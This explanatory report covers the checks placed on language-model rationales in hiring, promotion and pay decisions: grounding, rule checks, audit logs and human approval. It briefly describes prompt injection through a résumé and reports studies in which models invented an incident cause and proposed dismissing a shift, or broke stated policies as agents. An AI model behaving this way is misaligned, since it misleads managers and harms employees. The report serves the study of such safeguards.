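# Checks on AI-written reasons in workplace decisions: evidence, rules, records and human approval

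## How language models enter decisions about employees, and what can go wrong

Employers use software to help decide whom to hire, promote, pay more or dismiss. Some of this software now includes a language model, a program that can write out the reasons for a recommendation. Written reasons are easier to follow than a bare score, and a manager can discuss them with the employee. They can also contain errors that are hard to spot, because the program writes just as smoothly when it lacks the relevant facts. Researchers and lawmakers have proposed several checks on these reasons, some better supported by evidence than others.

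Developers train a language model on a very large body of text, adjusting billions of internal numbers until the model predicts well which words come next. Further training gets it to follow instructions. When someone types in a question, the model produces a reply one word or part of a word at a time, each a plausible continuation of the text so far. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot work this way. An employer can connect a model to personnel files, which adds the relevant records to the text it continues. Without that connection, the model can still produce a convincing paragraph about an employee's strengths.

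Algorithmic management is older and broader than the use of language models. *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025), a study by the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, defines it as the use of software, with or without AI, to take over all or part of a task that human managers traditionally did. The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, a brief on the same survey of employers, lists fifteen uses. Some tools instruct workers, for instance by allocating shifts. Others monitor work speed, location or the tone of phone calls. Evaluation tools set targets, reward good performance, sanction poor performance or keep a leaderboard. A scheduling program that follows fixed rules counts as algorithmic management even though it contains no language model. The statistics may not include a manager who privately asks a chatbot whom to promote.

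### Where a model can stand in a decision

A language model can score people directly. It reads a résumé or a year of appraisal notes and returns a mark, a ranking or a shortlist. In that case the same model produces both the recommendation and the reasons for it, and there is no separate calculation to check the reasons against.

A language model can also explain a score that another program, the decision core, has computed. The decision core is the scoring, ranking or rule-based component that first produces a candidate decision. The model receives that result with some supporting data and writes a rationale, the text that justifies the recommendation. *LLM-Augmented Algorithmic Management* (2026), a design proposal from the Technical University of Sofia, keeps the model in this role, between a decision core and a layer of checks. A reviewer can at least compare the rationale with the core's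 inputs and output.

Finally, a model can answer a manager's questions. Eigner and Händler (2024), in *Determinants of LLM-Assisted Decision-Making*, describe this help using the economist Herbert Simon's three phases of a decision. While the manager is defining the problem, the model can summarise documents and suggest questions. It can then propose criteria and alternatives, and when the manager is ready to choose, it can compare the alternatives against the criteria. A manager might paste in notes on five employees and ask which deserves a raise. The manager chooses what to include, and the employer may have no record of the conversation.

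One product can combine these roles. A recruitment system might rank applicants with a conventional formula, have a model explain the ranking, and let the recruiter question the model about the runner-up. It still helps to distinguish the roles, because a check that works for one may not apply to another.

### How widely employers and managers use these tools

The large official surveys measure AI at work or algorithmic management in general. They do not separately measure the use of language models to write reasons for promotion or pay decisions, and their results depend heavily on who was surveyed.

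*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, estimates that 18% of US firms used AI in at least one business function between November 2025 and January 2026. Weighting firms by number of employees raises the figure to 32%, because large firms use AI more. Workers report more use than firms do. The Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026) gives a similar figure of 18% for firms, but also cites a survey of individuals in which 41% of workers used generative AI, which includes language models, for their work. Some of the difference arises because employees use tools that their firm has not formally adopted. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that by August 2026, 53% of US employees used AI in their jobs at least a few times a year and 32% at least a few times a week, while 49% said that their organisation had brought in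 AI tools.

Managers appear to use AI more than the people they manage. *The Organizational Transmission of AI* (Makridis, 2026) analysed Gallup data on more than 30,000 employees and found that adoption rises with rank. *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI* (Merritt, Dominski and colleagues, 2025) surveyed about 2,000 managers in the United States and the United Kingdom in November 2025, and around three-quarters said that their teams used AI at least weekly. That figure may be too high, because the managers came from an online panel whose members are more comfortable with digital tools than the general public.

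European estimates of algorithmic management vary even more. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) cites one survey in which it affects 42.3% of EU workers and another in which only 14.5% of firms use it. For *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU* (2025), the European Commission's Joint Research Centre asked workers about specific practices. Software allocated working hours to 24% of them and tasks to 21%, and 30% used AI to do their job. The OECD's employer survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries found much higher rates. In the US, 90% of firms had at least one tool, compared with an average of 79% in France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40% in Japan. These figures are high in large part because a firm was counted if it had any one of the fifteen uses.

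Of the tools in the OECD's figures, evaluation tools are the most closely related to decisions about promotion and pay. About 90% of US firms had them, compared with 35% of firms in the four European countries and 11% in Japan. Across all six countries, firms were less likely to use software to sanction poor performance (14%) than to reward good performance (23%).

SHRM, the American professional body for human resources staff, reports in *The State of AI in HR 2026* that 39% of respondents' organisations had AI in their human resources departments in December 2025, and 27% used it for recruiting. Uses included reading résumés automatically and matching candidates to jobs. These percentages are approximate, because SHRM did not weight its sample to match employers at large and the report gives the sample's size as 1,908 in one place and 1,722 in another. AHRI (2025), SHRM's Australian equivalent,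 found that 49% of employers used no AI in recruitment or selection. Among the rest, screening and shortlisting were some of the most common uses.

Polls by companies that sell résumé services contain more dramatic numbers. Resume Builder's *Half of Managers Use AI To Determine Who Gets Promoted and Fired* covers 1,342 US managers, six in ten of whom said they relied on AI for decisions about their direct reports. Of those who did, 78% used it for raises, 77% for promotions and 66% for layoffs. Because these percentages exclude managers who didn't rely on AI, the figure for promotions is a little under half of all the managers polled. Relying on AI could also mean anything from tidying the wording of a review to asking who should lose their job. Law and the Workplace's *Survey of Managers Highlights the Widespread Use and Potential Risks* (2025), a commentary by employment lawyers, introduces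 the results with "If a recent survey is to be believed".

The same caution applies to *3 in 5 Managers Use AI to Decide Who Gets Laid Off* (2026), which reports a July 2026 poll by ResumeTemplates.com. All 1,000 respondents already used AI and worked at companies with more than 500 employees, so the headline figure of 59% does not describe managers in general. The vendor polls do add some detail about which tools managers use. In the Resume Builder poll, 53% of the managers who used AI named ChatGPT as their main tool and nearly 30% named Copilot, according to The Hill's *Managers are using AI to determine raises, promotions, layoffs*. Both are general-purpose assistants, which suggests that much of this use is managers asking a chatbot questions, outside any system their employer built for personnel decisions.

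### Three failures

Managers have a reason to want written explanations. In the OECD survey, 60% of managers thought algorithmic tools had improved their decisions, yet 27% of those using the tools said they could not follow the software's logic, and 28% said nobody was clearly accountable when a decision was wrong. A plain-language rationale seems to address the first complaint, and perhaps some of the second, but it also creates problems.

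The most direct failure is an unsupported reason, a statement in the rationale that no identifiable record backs up. Language models sometimes produce false statements or cite documents that do not exist, which researchers call hallucination. In a rationale, this might be a qualification the employee never earned or a policy clause that does not exist. Such a claim can appear among true ones in the same confident tone, leaving the reader no cue to tell them apart. Eigner and Händler distinguish hallucination from unfaithful reasoning, where the model's stated reasons differ from what produced its output. A rationale can therefore misstate why an employee was ranked first even if every sentence in it is true.

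Bias amplification means that a disparity between groups is larger after an organisation starts using a system than it was in the system's inputs or in people's unaided decisions. In an invented example, managers working alone promote 12% of eligible men and 10% of eligible women. If the figures with the system are 13% and 8%, the gap has grown from two percentage points to five, and the system has amplified the bias. If the gap stays at two points, the system has reproduced the bias without amplifying it, which may still be unfair or unlawful.

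*LLM-Augmented Algorithmic Management* traces the amplification of bias to two sources: the model's training text and the organisation's own records, such as old appraisals that were harsher on one group. The wording of an explanation can add to the effect by dwelling on one candidate's strengths and another's gaps. *AI gets promoted to interviewer status in hiring, report finds* (Tilo, 2026) describes a poll of more than 500 human resources professionals by the software vendor BambooHR, in which eight in ten had come across biases or other problems in their language models. That figure combines bias with every other kind of problem and is based on respondents' impressions, so it cannot show whether any disparity grew.

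Automation dependence develops when a manager routinely defers to the system and gradually loses the habit or skill of judging without it. It is more lasting than over-reliance, which means following a recommendation in a case where it is wrong and can happen just once. A manager who opens the ranking before reading any appraisals, year after year, may become unable to say what a strong candidate looks like. *LLM-Augmented Algorithmic Management* warns that fluent explanations could make this worse by giving readers an illusion of understanding. This prediction is plausible, but only experiments with managers and reviewers can settle how far it holds.

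The failures also make each other worse. An invented reason does little harm if the manager checks it, but a manager who has stopped checking will miss both invented reasons and biased rankings.

### Four controls and one invented case

Four controls recur in proposals for dealing with these failures:

- Grounding: the system retrieves records and policies and ties each claim in the rationale to one of them.
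- Constraint checks: software compares the decision with explicit rules and returns pass, fail or inconclusive.
- Provenance records: a log keeps the inputs, sources, model and policy versions, checks and approvals behind each decision.
- Human approval: nothing takes effect until a person with authority to refuse has recorded a decision.

Most firms that use algorithmic management have some safeguards. Nearly 90% of managers in the OECD survey said their firm had at least one measure, such as guidelines, audits or a complaints channel. The OECD says more research is needed on whether these measures work.

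An invented case shows what each control does. A firm may promote staff who have at least 24 months in post and an average performance rating of at least 4.0. The decision core ranks Employee A first. A language model then writes a rationale with three claims about A. The last claim is about a migration project, which is the transfer of the firm's data or software to a new system.

| Claim in the rationale | Personnel records | Written promotion rule |
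|---|---|---|
| A has 30 months in post | Confirm it | At least 24 months |
| A has an average rating of 4.2 | Confirm it | At least 4.0 |
| A led a migration project | No record exists | No rule about projects |

A constraint check correctly returns a pass because A meets both conditions. The rule does not cover migration projects, so the check does not test that claim. The decision therefore complies with the firm's policy even though one of the three reasons given for it is made up.

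The invented claim did not affect the ranking, because the decision core finished before the model wrote anything. It could still affect the outcome if the runner-up also meets both conditions, since the manager then has a real choice to make and leading a large project is the sort of achievement that could decide it. The claim could also affect later decisions, because systems of this type can retrieve earlier decisions as evidence for new ones. If the firm files the rationale with its approval, a search next year for A's achievements could return the migration project in what looks like an official document.

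Grounding is the control that fits this error, because a search for a record supporting the claim would find nothing. That would not prove the claim false, since A may have led a project that nobody logged, and someone who worked with A would have to say whether that happened. Grounding also does not establish that A deserved to come first. A provenance record would let an investigator find out later that the claim had no source and who approved the promotion anyway, but a log alone would not prevent the promotion. The manager who approves the promotion could catch the error by asking A about the project, but may well trust the third claim after looking up the first two and finding them correct.

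A's rating of 4.2 is in the records and satisfies the rule, so it passes both the grounding check and the constraint check. But if A's supervisors have for years rated people like A more generously than equally good colleagues, the rating is a biased measure of performance, even though it was recorded accurately. Nothing in A's file would show this, so the firm would have to compare ratings and promotions across many employees to find it.

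## Separating the decision from its explanation and checking it against rules

In the promotion case, the language model wrote its rationale only after the decision core had ranked Employee A first. *LLM-Augmented Algorithmic Management*, the March 2026 Sofia proposal by Nikolay Hinov and Maria Ivanova, describes a system built around that order. Because the decision exists before any text about it, software can check it against the employer's written rules without relying on the model's explanation.

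### The Sofia design

Hinov and Ivanova assume the employer already has a decision core and add the language model as a second layer. A third layer, for verification and governance, limits what the model may read and holds back its output until the checks are complete. The second layer uses the employer's policies to guide the model's wording, and the third uses them to test the decision.

All four controls belong to the third layer. Grounding draws on policies, contracts and project documents, and attaches sources to key claims. Constraint checks cover rules such as spending limits, eligibility criteria and the separation of duties, which stops one person from both requesting and approving a payment. The provenance record is a log that nobody can alter without leaving a trace. Human approval follows set roles, so each case has a responsible reviewer and can be escalated to someone more senior.

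The third layer is also a security measure. A document that the model reads can contain hidden instructions, an attack called prompt injection. An applicant might write in a résumé that the system should rank them first. If the model has no influence over the ranking, the instruction can corrupt the rationale but does not change the order of candidates.

Hinov and Ivanova walk through a decision in six steps. Their example is a request such as a purchase, but the same steps fit A's promotion:

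1. The decision core proposes promoting A and attaches the data behind the proposal, such as A's months in post and average rating.
2. The governance layer retrieves the current promotion policy and relevant earlier decisions, within the limits of what the system may access.
3. The language model writes a rationale that refers to these sources, states its assumptions and points out where evidence is incomplete.
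4. Software evaluates the rules and returns pass, conditional, fail or inconclusive. A conditional result means that the decision can go ahead once someone supplies further evidence or approval.
5. A failed or inconclusive case goes to a human reviewer, together with the sources, the rule results, the rationale and the options for an override.
6. The system writes an audit record that includes the policy version, the rule results and the reviewer's decision with its reasons.

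Hinov and Ivanova do not make clear whether a person must act before a decision that passes the checks takes effect. They write in one passage that the system cannot commit a decision without a recorded human action, and in another that low-risk decisions can run automatically as long as they are logged. A promotion is not low-risk for the people competing for it. For high-impact decisions, they suggest approval by two people or sign-off by an expert. For personnel decisions, they also want explicit criteria and no use of protected attributes such as sex or ethnicity.

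The model writes its rationale before the software checks the rules, so the reviewer of a failed case receives a fluent argument for a decision that broke a rule. An employer could avoid this by running the check first, since the check does not depend on the rationale.

### A simulation with assumed results

Hinov and Ivanova simulated 120 decisions using the design. The decision core alone took 100.3 milliseconds on average, and adding the language model and the checks raised this by about 15.5%, to 115.8 milliseconds. Of the 120 decisions, 113 (94.2%) passed their rule checks, and the other seven went to review. "Explanation validity" averaged 85.6%.

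These figures came from a simulation, not a working system. The researchers drew the baseline times at random from a bell curve centred on 100.1 milliseconds and set the slowdown with a factor centred on 1.156. They drew the validity scores from a bell curve centred on 0.858, with a standard deviation of 0.03. The average of 120 such draws will almost always fall within one percentage point of 85.8%, however good or bad real explanations might be. The article's own table of settings includes the pass rate of 113 in 120. The results therefore roughly reproduce the values the researchers chose, and cannot show that the controls catch errors. Hinov and Ivanova describe the values as design-level indicators and "not empirical performance benchmarks".

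The journal published the peer reviews of *LLM-Augmented Algorithmic Management* alongside the article. One reviewer called the simulation "too weak to support several of the practical claims" and asked who would score the validity of an explanation in a real system. In response, Hinov and Ivanova separated four qualities: whether the claims are true, whether records support them, whether they are consistent with the explicit rules, and whether readers find the text useful. The simulated score measures none of these. Another reviewer asked for a comparison with the best existing systems, but Hinov and Ivanova declined because they had no comparable baseline.

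The reviewers also noted that the simulation leaves out waiting time for human review, disagreement between human reviewers and mistakes by the checks themselves. These could easily matter more than the extra 15 milliseconds, since a person who spends ten minutes on a failed case adds far more delay than any software in the simulation. Hinov and Ivanova acknowledged the omissions and narrowed their claims, and the four reviewers then raised no further objections.

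### A sales system that puts the model first

*Split the Labor* (Wu, 2026) describes a system in use that reads recorded sales conversations at the software company Atlassian and chooses, from a fixed list, the reasons a deal ended as it did. The language model interprets the evidence before the decision, and fixed arithmetic then combines its interpretations into a conclusion. Wu argues that a model given all the conversations at once fails to keep each conclusion linked to the source that supports it, and produces a conclusion even when there is little evidence.

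The model reads each conversation separately, with limited material from earlier ones and nothing from later ones. For each, it returns a proposed reason, a reliability grade, a short rationale and a pointer to the source. A long enough conversation scores 1.0 if its rationale is grounded and 0.3 if not. Most short conversations score zero. The system records a reason once its total reaches 1.0, which takes either one conversation scoring 1.0 or at least four scoring 0.3. Below that total, it abstains and leaves the reason unrecorded.

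The rationale has more influence here than in the Sofia design because its presence can raise a source's weight from 0.3 to 1.0. An invented rationale wrongly accepted as grounded could therefore change the conclusion as well as its presentation.

Wu tested several ways of reading the conversations while keeping the arithmetic the same. In the results below, precision is the share of the system's stated reasons that were correct, and recall is the share of correct reasons that it found. F1 combines the two for each deal and is then averaged across deals.

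| Reading method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations in one prompt | 0.645 | 0.607 | 0.614 |
| Each conversation separately, with earlier context | 0.824 | 0.459 | 0.587 |
| The same, with the most common reason as a fallback | 0.772 | 0.554 | 0.614 |

Separate reading made fewer false statements but missed more reasons. The fallback recovered some of these by guessing the most common reason among deals with a similar number of conversations, without evidence about the deal itself. The test covered only 33 deals, and Wu warns that the ordering of the methods may be due to chance. The test also provides no evidence on abstention, because the case selection excluded every deal whose correct answer was that the reason could not be determined.

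Wu also identifies a flaw in the system's arithmetic, which adds up the sources in favour of a reason and ignores the sources that are silent. Suppose that a reason applies to 20% of deals, and that the model reports it in 90% of conversations when it applies and in 20% when it does not. If *n* independent conversations include *k* that support the reason, the correct calculation is:

log-odds = log(0.2/0.8) + *k* × log(0.9/0.2) + (*n* − *k*) × log(0.1/0.8)

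If two out of three conversations support a reason, its probability is about 39%, but if two out of six do, it falls to about 0.1%, because four conversations count against it. The system gives both cases the same total. An employer who credited staff with "leadership" whenever two colleagues mentioned it would make a similar mistake, favouring people just for having received more feedback. Wu derives a correction but has not put it into use.

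The deployed system writes only into empty fields, so it never overwrites a human entry. It marks its entries as machine-generated and links them to their sources so that an employee can dispute a particular inference. If a busy salesperson leaves a field blank, the system's reason may be the only one on file. Wu notes that the records concern identifiable employees' work and could be used in performance management. Nobody has studied how the system's output affects people's decisions, including whether managers use the links or treat the entries as final.

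### Turning a promotion policy into a check

A constraint check needs a rule that a computer can evaluate, which programmers call policy-as-code. The promotion policy from the earlier case fits on one line:

`eligible if months_in_post >= 24 and average_rating >= 4.0`

The system next needs the facts. If the personnel database has a field for each one, ordinary software can read them. If they are in free text, such as appraisal notes, a language model may have to extract them, and it can get them wrong.

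The software then marks each condition as true, false or unknown. Because the rule joins its conditions with "and", one false condition is enough for a fail, even when another fact is missing. If no condition is false but at least one is unknown, the result is inconclusive. Adding three colleagues to the case shows the possible outcomes:

| Employee | Months in post | Average rating | Result | What happens next |
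|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 4.2 | Pass | The approving manager considers the case |
| B | 26 | 3.8 | Fail | A reviewer rejects the promotion or records an exception |
| C | 31 | Missing | Inconclusive | Someone looks for the missing rating |
| D | 22 | Missing | Fail | As for B, since no rating could make D eligible |

Employee C's case shows why a check needs a third result besides pass and fail. Software that treated the missing rating as zero would fail C because of a gap in the employer's records, while software that skipped the condition would pass C without evidence.

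*Policy-as-Logic for Robust Reasoning over Rules* (Nair, Lipka and Daly, 2026) describes a more general version built at IBM. A language model translates the policy into formal logic once. For each case, another model fills in a list of required facts from the text without seeing the policy. A conventional program called a solver then applies the logic to those facts. The same facts always produce the same result, which a language model that rereads the policy for each case cannot guarantee.

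Their system can also use defaults to produce the most likely outcome when a fact is missing. That may suit a baggage-fee calculator, but in a promotion check it would turn C's inconclusive result into an answer. The checker in *FOL-Proof* (2026) is more cautious and abstains whenever its search is incomplete or it meets a construction it cannot handle.

### How often translation goes wrong

A solver applies the rule it receives, even if that rule differs from the employer's policy. *FOL-Proof* points out that formal logic moves the risk of error to the step where the policy is translated into logic. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) defines two properties of a good translation. A sound translation allows only what the policy's author intended to allow, and a complete one allows everything the author intended to allow.

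A small mistake in translating a policy into a rule can make the rule incomplete or unsound. If a programmer writes "more than 24 months" instead of "at least 24", the rule is still sound but no longer complete, because it wrongly excludes someone with exactly 24 months. If the programmer writes "or" instead of "and", the rule is complete but unsound, because it makes a new employee with one good rating eligible. No software can fully verify a translation, because only the policy's author knows the intended meaning.

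Nair and colleagues compared their system with language models that read the policy and answered directly. They tested four models on about 300 cases for each set of rules, except the basketball rules, which had 216. The ranges below give the share of exactly correct answers across the models.

| Rules | Model answers directly | Model extracts facts, solver applies rules |
|---|---|---|
| Airline ticket and baggage costs | 1–38% | 61–100% |
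| Income tax | 0–10% | 31% |
| Basketball player transactions | 12–39% | 36–50% |
| Workplace conduct | 95–96% | 93–97% |

The solver helped most where the rules involved calculation. It also made answers less sensitive to wording. When the researchers rephrased the tax questions, the models that answered directly got none right, while the solver-based system stayed close to its original accuracy. However, all four models scored only 31% on tax with the solver. They shared one translation of the tax rules, which suggests that the translation limited their scores, and Nair and colleagues acknowledge that some of their translations had known gaps. The solver did not improve results on the workplace rules, such as a ban on working under the influence of alcohol, because those rules were simple.

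*DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) gave models the harder task of writing a new program from the rules and facts of each case. On a set of deliberately difficult tax calculations, the best result was 44.4%. Worked examples could help a lot, raising OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 2.5% to 77.9% correct on difficult baggage-fee cases. The tested models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

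The type of error matters as much as the rate. When a program crashes, it produces no answer, and the employer can send the case to a person. But Dou and colleagues found that many programs ran without crashing and gave the wrong answer, which in a personnel system would look like an ordinary pass or fail. *DAR* (Dou, Jurayj and colleagues, 2026) reports that letting models look up rules as they needed them helped the strongest models but often made weaker ones worse at numerical tasks.

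These error rates are relevant mainly to bonus schemes or leave policies with many exceptions and cross-references, which an employer would be more tempted to have a model translate. They do not apply to a promotion rule with two thresholds, which a programmer can write by hand and test on a dozen invented employees.

*Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) keeps the source sentence with each formal rule, so an auditor can compare the two and find translation errors more easily. However, its system enforces duties that contain the word "must" only as permissions. A policy that managers must interview every eligible candidate would merely allow them to do so.

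Agreement between two independent translations gives some reassurance, but both can contain the same mistake. *FCP* (2026) describes a rule that rejected any payment that would take a gift card over a $500 cap. The rule did not specify whether a $5 bonus counted towards the cap. Both translators assumed that it did, contrary to the literal reading, and the system certified three pieces of code that broke the rule. The system also issued 87 correct certificates in the same studies, so false assurance was rare, but the translators' agreement made these errors harder to suspect.

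People can check translations too, if the translations are readable. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, studied the policies that control who can use which files and services. When participants in their user study reviewed changes to such policies, a plain-language summary derived from the formal rule raised accuracy on the hardest part from 39% to 93%. Vatsa and colleagues found that language models explained policies fluently but could not reason precisely about what the policies allowed, so their tool checks each simplified summary against the formal rule and rejects those that differ too much from it.

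### Policies and instructions with more than one meaning

Some translation errors begin with the policy itself. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (Cao, 2026) examined the written policies in two customer-service tests for AI agents, which are models that can take actions such as changing a booking. Cao found 17 gaps, ambiguities or contradictions, 15 of them in the airline policy. For example, the airline policy banned changes to basic economy flights but allowed cabin upgrades, without specifying whether a passenger could upgrade first and then change the flight.

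The three models handled such gaps differently, and sometimes the same model varied between attempts. On seven affected airline tasks, they matched the test's official answer 37% of the time, compared with 51% on the other airline tasks. The test accepted only one answer where several were defensible, so the lower score does not show that the models broke the policy more often.

A retail policy in the same study also had gaps, but they had no effect because the ordering software blocked the disputed actions. A promotion check would settle ambiguity in a similar way. If the policy does not specify whether "average rating" means all years or the last three, the programmer must choose, and the software applies that choice to everyone. This is more consistent than leaving each manager to decide, but it lets a programmer make personnel policy, perhaps without anyone noticing. Cao recommends correcting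 the policy's wording instead of individual cases. When the maintainers of the airline test corrected tasks one by one, they gave opposite answers to two tasks that depended on the same clause. An employer that gave such opposite answers would treat two employees differently under the same rule.

Managers' instructions can be just as unclear. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu, 2026) tested four models on 30 business scenarios, each with three deliberate ambiguities. Some contained vague terms such as "highly effective", while others lacked necessary context, used unclear grammar or set contradictory requirements. The models identified between 83% and 96% of the ambiguities. However, the researchers had given them definitions and examples and told them to find exactly three ambiguities in each scenario, so the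 results do not show that a model would notice a problem in an ordinary request from a manager.

Management experts then answered the clarifying questions from Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best-performing model. With all three ambiguities resolved, the model's adherence to the stated constraints rose from 3.15 to 4.53 on a five-point scale. Another language model gave these scores, and its rankings broadly agreed with those of 16 practising managers. Part of the improvement was probably inevitable, since some of the original tasks contained contradictory requirements.

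The scores for how actionable the advice was hardly changed whether or not the model had the information it needed, so a manager cannot conclude from a decisive tone that the instructions were clear enough.

Ozturk Birim and colleagues also gave the models flawed instructions. Three of the four accepted a plan that defined "broad market adoption" of a global product as 100 users in the first month. Only DeepSeek 3.2 Chat complied with an instruction to invent a cause for an incident report, and it proposed dismissing an entire night shift. The researchers used only one scenario for each kind of flaw, which is too few to rank the models but enough to show that some will help carry out an unethical instruction about staff.

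A model that can take actions may break even clear rules. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) presents 41 tasks, each with a feature that could lead an agent into misconduct. In one, a customer claims that the company approved a 20% credit, but the staff's record shows that the company refused it. Every model committed some violations, and these included actions that a stated policy forbade. This is a reason to run the rule check in software separate from the model it checks.

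### What a pass leaves open

Suppose the employer adds "shows leadership potential" to its promotion rule. No database field contains this, so a language model would have to read A's appraisals and answer yes or no. The solver would then process that opinion in the same way as A's 30 months in post, and the final pass would look equally objective. Nair and colleagues similarly conclude that when a rule depends on a subjective judgement, the extraction step makes that judgement and the solver adds little.

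The employer could replace the phrase with a measurable requirement, such as having led a team of three for six months. That is easier to check, but it rewards people whose managers have already given them a team. In their reply to the reviewers of *LLM-Augmented Algorithmic Management*, Hinov and Ivanova suggest leaving policies that require a lot of judgement to people and limiting automatic checks to matters such as thresholds and eligibility. Under that approach, a check for leadership potential would always return an inconclusive result, and the case would go to a reviewer.

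A check can also give the wrong result because its data are wrong or incomplete. If the personnel system shows 30 months because someone entered the wrong start date, A passes when the true figure might be 20. Wu and Gong (2026), in *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, use the term policy-invisible violation for an action that looks acceptable but breaks a policy because of facts the system doesn't have. If the employer bars promotion during a final disciplinary warning, and only the legal department's files record those warnings, a check that reads only the personnel database will pass an employee who should fail. Listing the facts each rule needs, and returning inconclusive when the system cannot obtain one, would prevent this particular error.

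Passing the check also does not show that the rule is fair. A policy might restart the 24-month clock for promotion after any absence longer than three months. It does not mention sex, but it would delay promotion for many women who take maternity leave. The software would enforce it accurately and without exceptions, so a sympathetic manager could no longer overlook it. To find the problem, the employer would have to compare outcomes across groups of employees, as it would with biased ratings.

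Separating the decision from its explanation has a similar limit, because the manager reads the explanation before deciding. Suppose A and the runner-up both pass, and the decision core puts A ahead by a fraction of a point. A rationale that describes A's achievements vividly and covers the runner-up in one sentence could make a near tie look like an easy choice, even though the language model had no formal part in the decision and every rule check was correct. Hinov and Ivanova propose regularly reviewing a sample of rationales for slanted framing, but they have not tested whether such reviews would detect it.

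## Grounding reasons in evidence

The rule check passed A's promotion without testing the claim about a migration project. Grounding, which ties each claim to a record, is meant to catch such errors. Most evidence on how well it works comes from web research, legal questions and business data, and much less comes from personnel files.

### From records to checked claims

Grounded systems usually rely on retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of documents and adds the relevant passages to the language model's prompt. For A's promotion, the process could run as follows:

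1. The system retrieves A's personnel record, recent appraisals and the promotion policy.
2. The language model writes the rationale from these passages and attaches citations to its statements.
3. Software splits the rationale into single claims. "A has 30 months in post and a rating of 4.2" becomes two claims, because the records might support one and contradict the other.
4. A checker, often another language model, compares each claim with the passage cited for it.
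5. The system deletes the unsupported claims or flags them for the manager.

The comparison in step 4 is narrower than fact-checking. The checker assumes the passage is true and tests only whether the claim follows from it, a relation researchers call entailment.

If the system flags the migration project in step 5, the manager can find out whether it was real. If the system deletes it instead, the manager never learns that the model may have invented something, and employee A loses the credit if the project was real.

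Some claims are only partly supported. *Mitigating Fabrication in Multi-Stage LLM Pipelines for Hiring* (2026) compares model outputs with the original résumés and sorts fabrications into five types. Some are invented, such as a false identity detail or a skill that the résumé lacks. Others distort something real by inflating a candidate's role or dropping a qualifier such as "basic" or "prototype". If A built a prototype of a payroll system, "A built a payroll system" is an exaggeration, but a checker that looks only for matching subject matter would pass it.

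### Measuring support and citations

Three measures are common:

share of claims supported = supported claims ÷ all claims

citation recall = claims fully supported by their own citations ÷ claims that need a citation

citation precision = citations that help support their claim ÷ all citations

*On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) traces the claim-level versions of recall and precision to ALCE, a 2023 benchmark. The details vary between studies. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), for example, a claim that needs a citation but has none scores zero for recall, and a citation counts towards precision if it supports some of the claim's key points.

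The records support two of the three claims about A, so the share supported is 2 ÷ 3, or about 67%. The other two measures depend on where the model puts its citations:

| Citations in A's rationale | Share supported | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct ones for months and rating, none for the project | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/2 |
| The same, plus an irrelevant appraisal for the project | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
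| A correct one for months only | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/1 |

Precision is perfect in the last row even though two claims have no citation, so researchers report it alongside recall. All three measures give every claim equal weight. If the model added seven trivial but well-documented facts about A, the share supported would rise from 67% to 90%, but the promotion could still depend on the invented project.

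### Why a supported reason can be a bad one

A good reason for a promotion needs more than a source. It should be true, supported by a record, relevant to the decision and, together with the other reasons, sufficient to justify it. These properties can come apart:

| Property | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| True | It matches what happened | A did lead a project, but nobody logged it, so the claim is true and unsupported |
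| Supported | An identifiable record backs it | An appraisal credits A with a colleague's work by mistake, so the claim is supported and false |
| Relevant | It bears on the criteria for the decision | A's security pass is up to date, which is true and supported but has no bearing on promotion |
| Sufficient | The reasons together justify the choice | A's 30 months and 4.2 rating justify calling A eligible, but not preferring A to a runner-up who also qualifies |

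Many answers that are supported by evidence can still be wrong. In *Toward Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Enterprise Retail Workflows over Heterogeneous Data Sources* (2026), a judge with no access to the correct answers checked whether the retrieved evidence supported every claim in each of 16,800 answers. About a third of the answers failed. Another 24.7% were supported but incorrect, or 37% of all the supported answers. This can happen when a system accurately reads the sales figures for the wrong month. Lack of support predicted error much more reliably than support predicted correctness, since fewer than 3% of the unsupported answers were correct.

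A source can also support a claim that is irrelevant to the question. *Attribute or Abstain* (Gibba, Mandara and Mohamed, 2026) found this in a test of company research in six African markets. With two simple retrieval systems, the cited page supported 98% of the judged claims, and the systems declined to answer any question about companies the researchers had made up. A multi-step system using the same language model never correctly answered a question about a named company. It substituted other firms, including for 5 of the 24 fictitious names. Its precision was 68% when claims about the wrong company were counted as errors.

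The same mistake in a personnel system would credit one employee with the achievements of another who has a similar name. A checker that only compares the claim with the passage could miss this, so the system should also match the employee's identification number.

Bias in the records is harder to catch. Suppose A's appraisal calls A "more committed" than a colleague who had just returned from parental leave. The rationale quotes the appraisal correctly and the checker passes it, but the supervisor may have been judging the colleague's leave rather than the work. If so, the citation makes a biased opinion look like a documented fact. Citations also do not show whether a reason produced the ranking, even when the reason has all four properties.

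### How often retrieval systems make unsupported claims

Legal research is a useful comparison because, like a promotion rationale, it depends on specific documents and rules. In a 2025 study, Magesh and colleagues found hallucinations in 17–33% of responses from commercial legal research tools, according to *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026). Newer tools may do better. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* also argues that the rate a study reports depends on how complete its reference database is. The same problem arises in a personnel system with incomplete files.

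Results vary widely for deep research systems, which search the web and write long reports with citations. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites one benchmark on which citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. On another, with tasks drawn from real use of the search service Perplexity, the best system scored 65% for citation quality and 68% for factual accuracy. These scores come from different tasks and scoring rules, so they do not give employers a single error rate to apply to their own systems.

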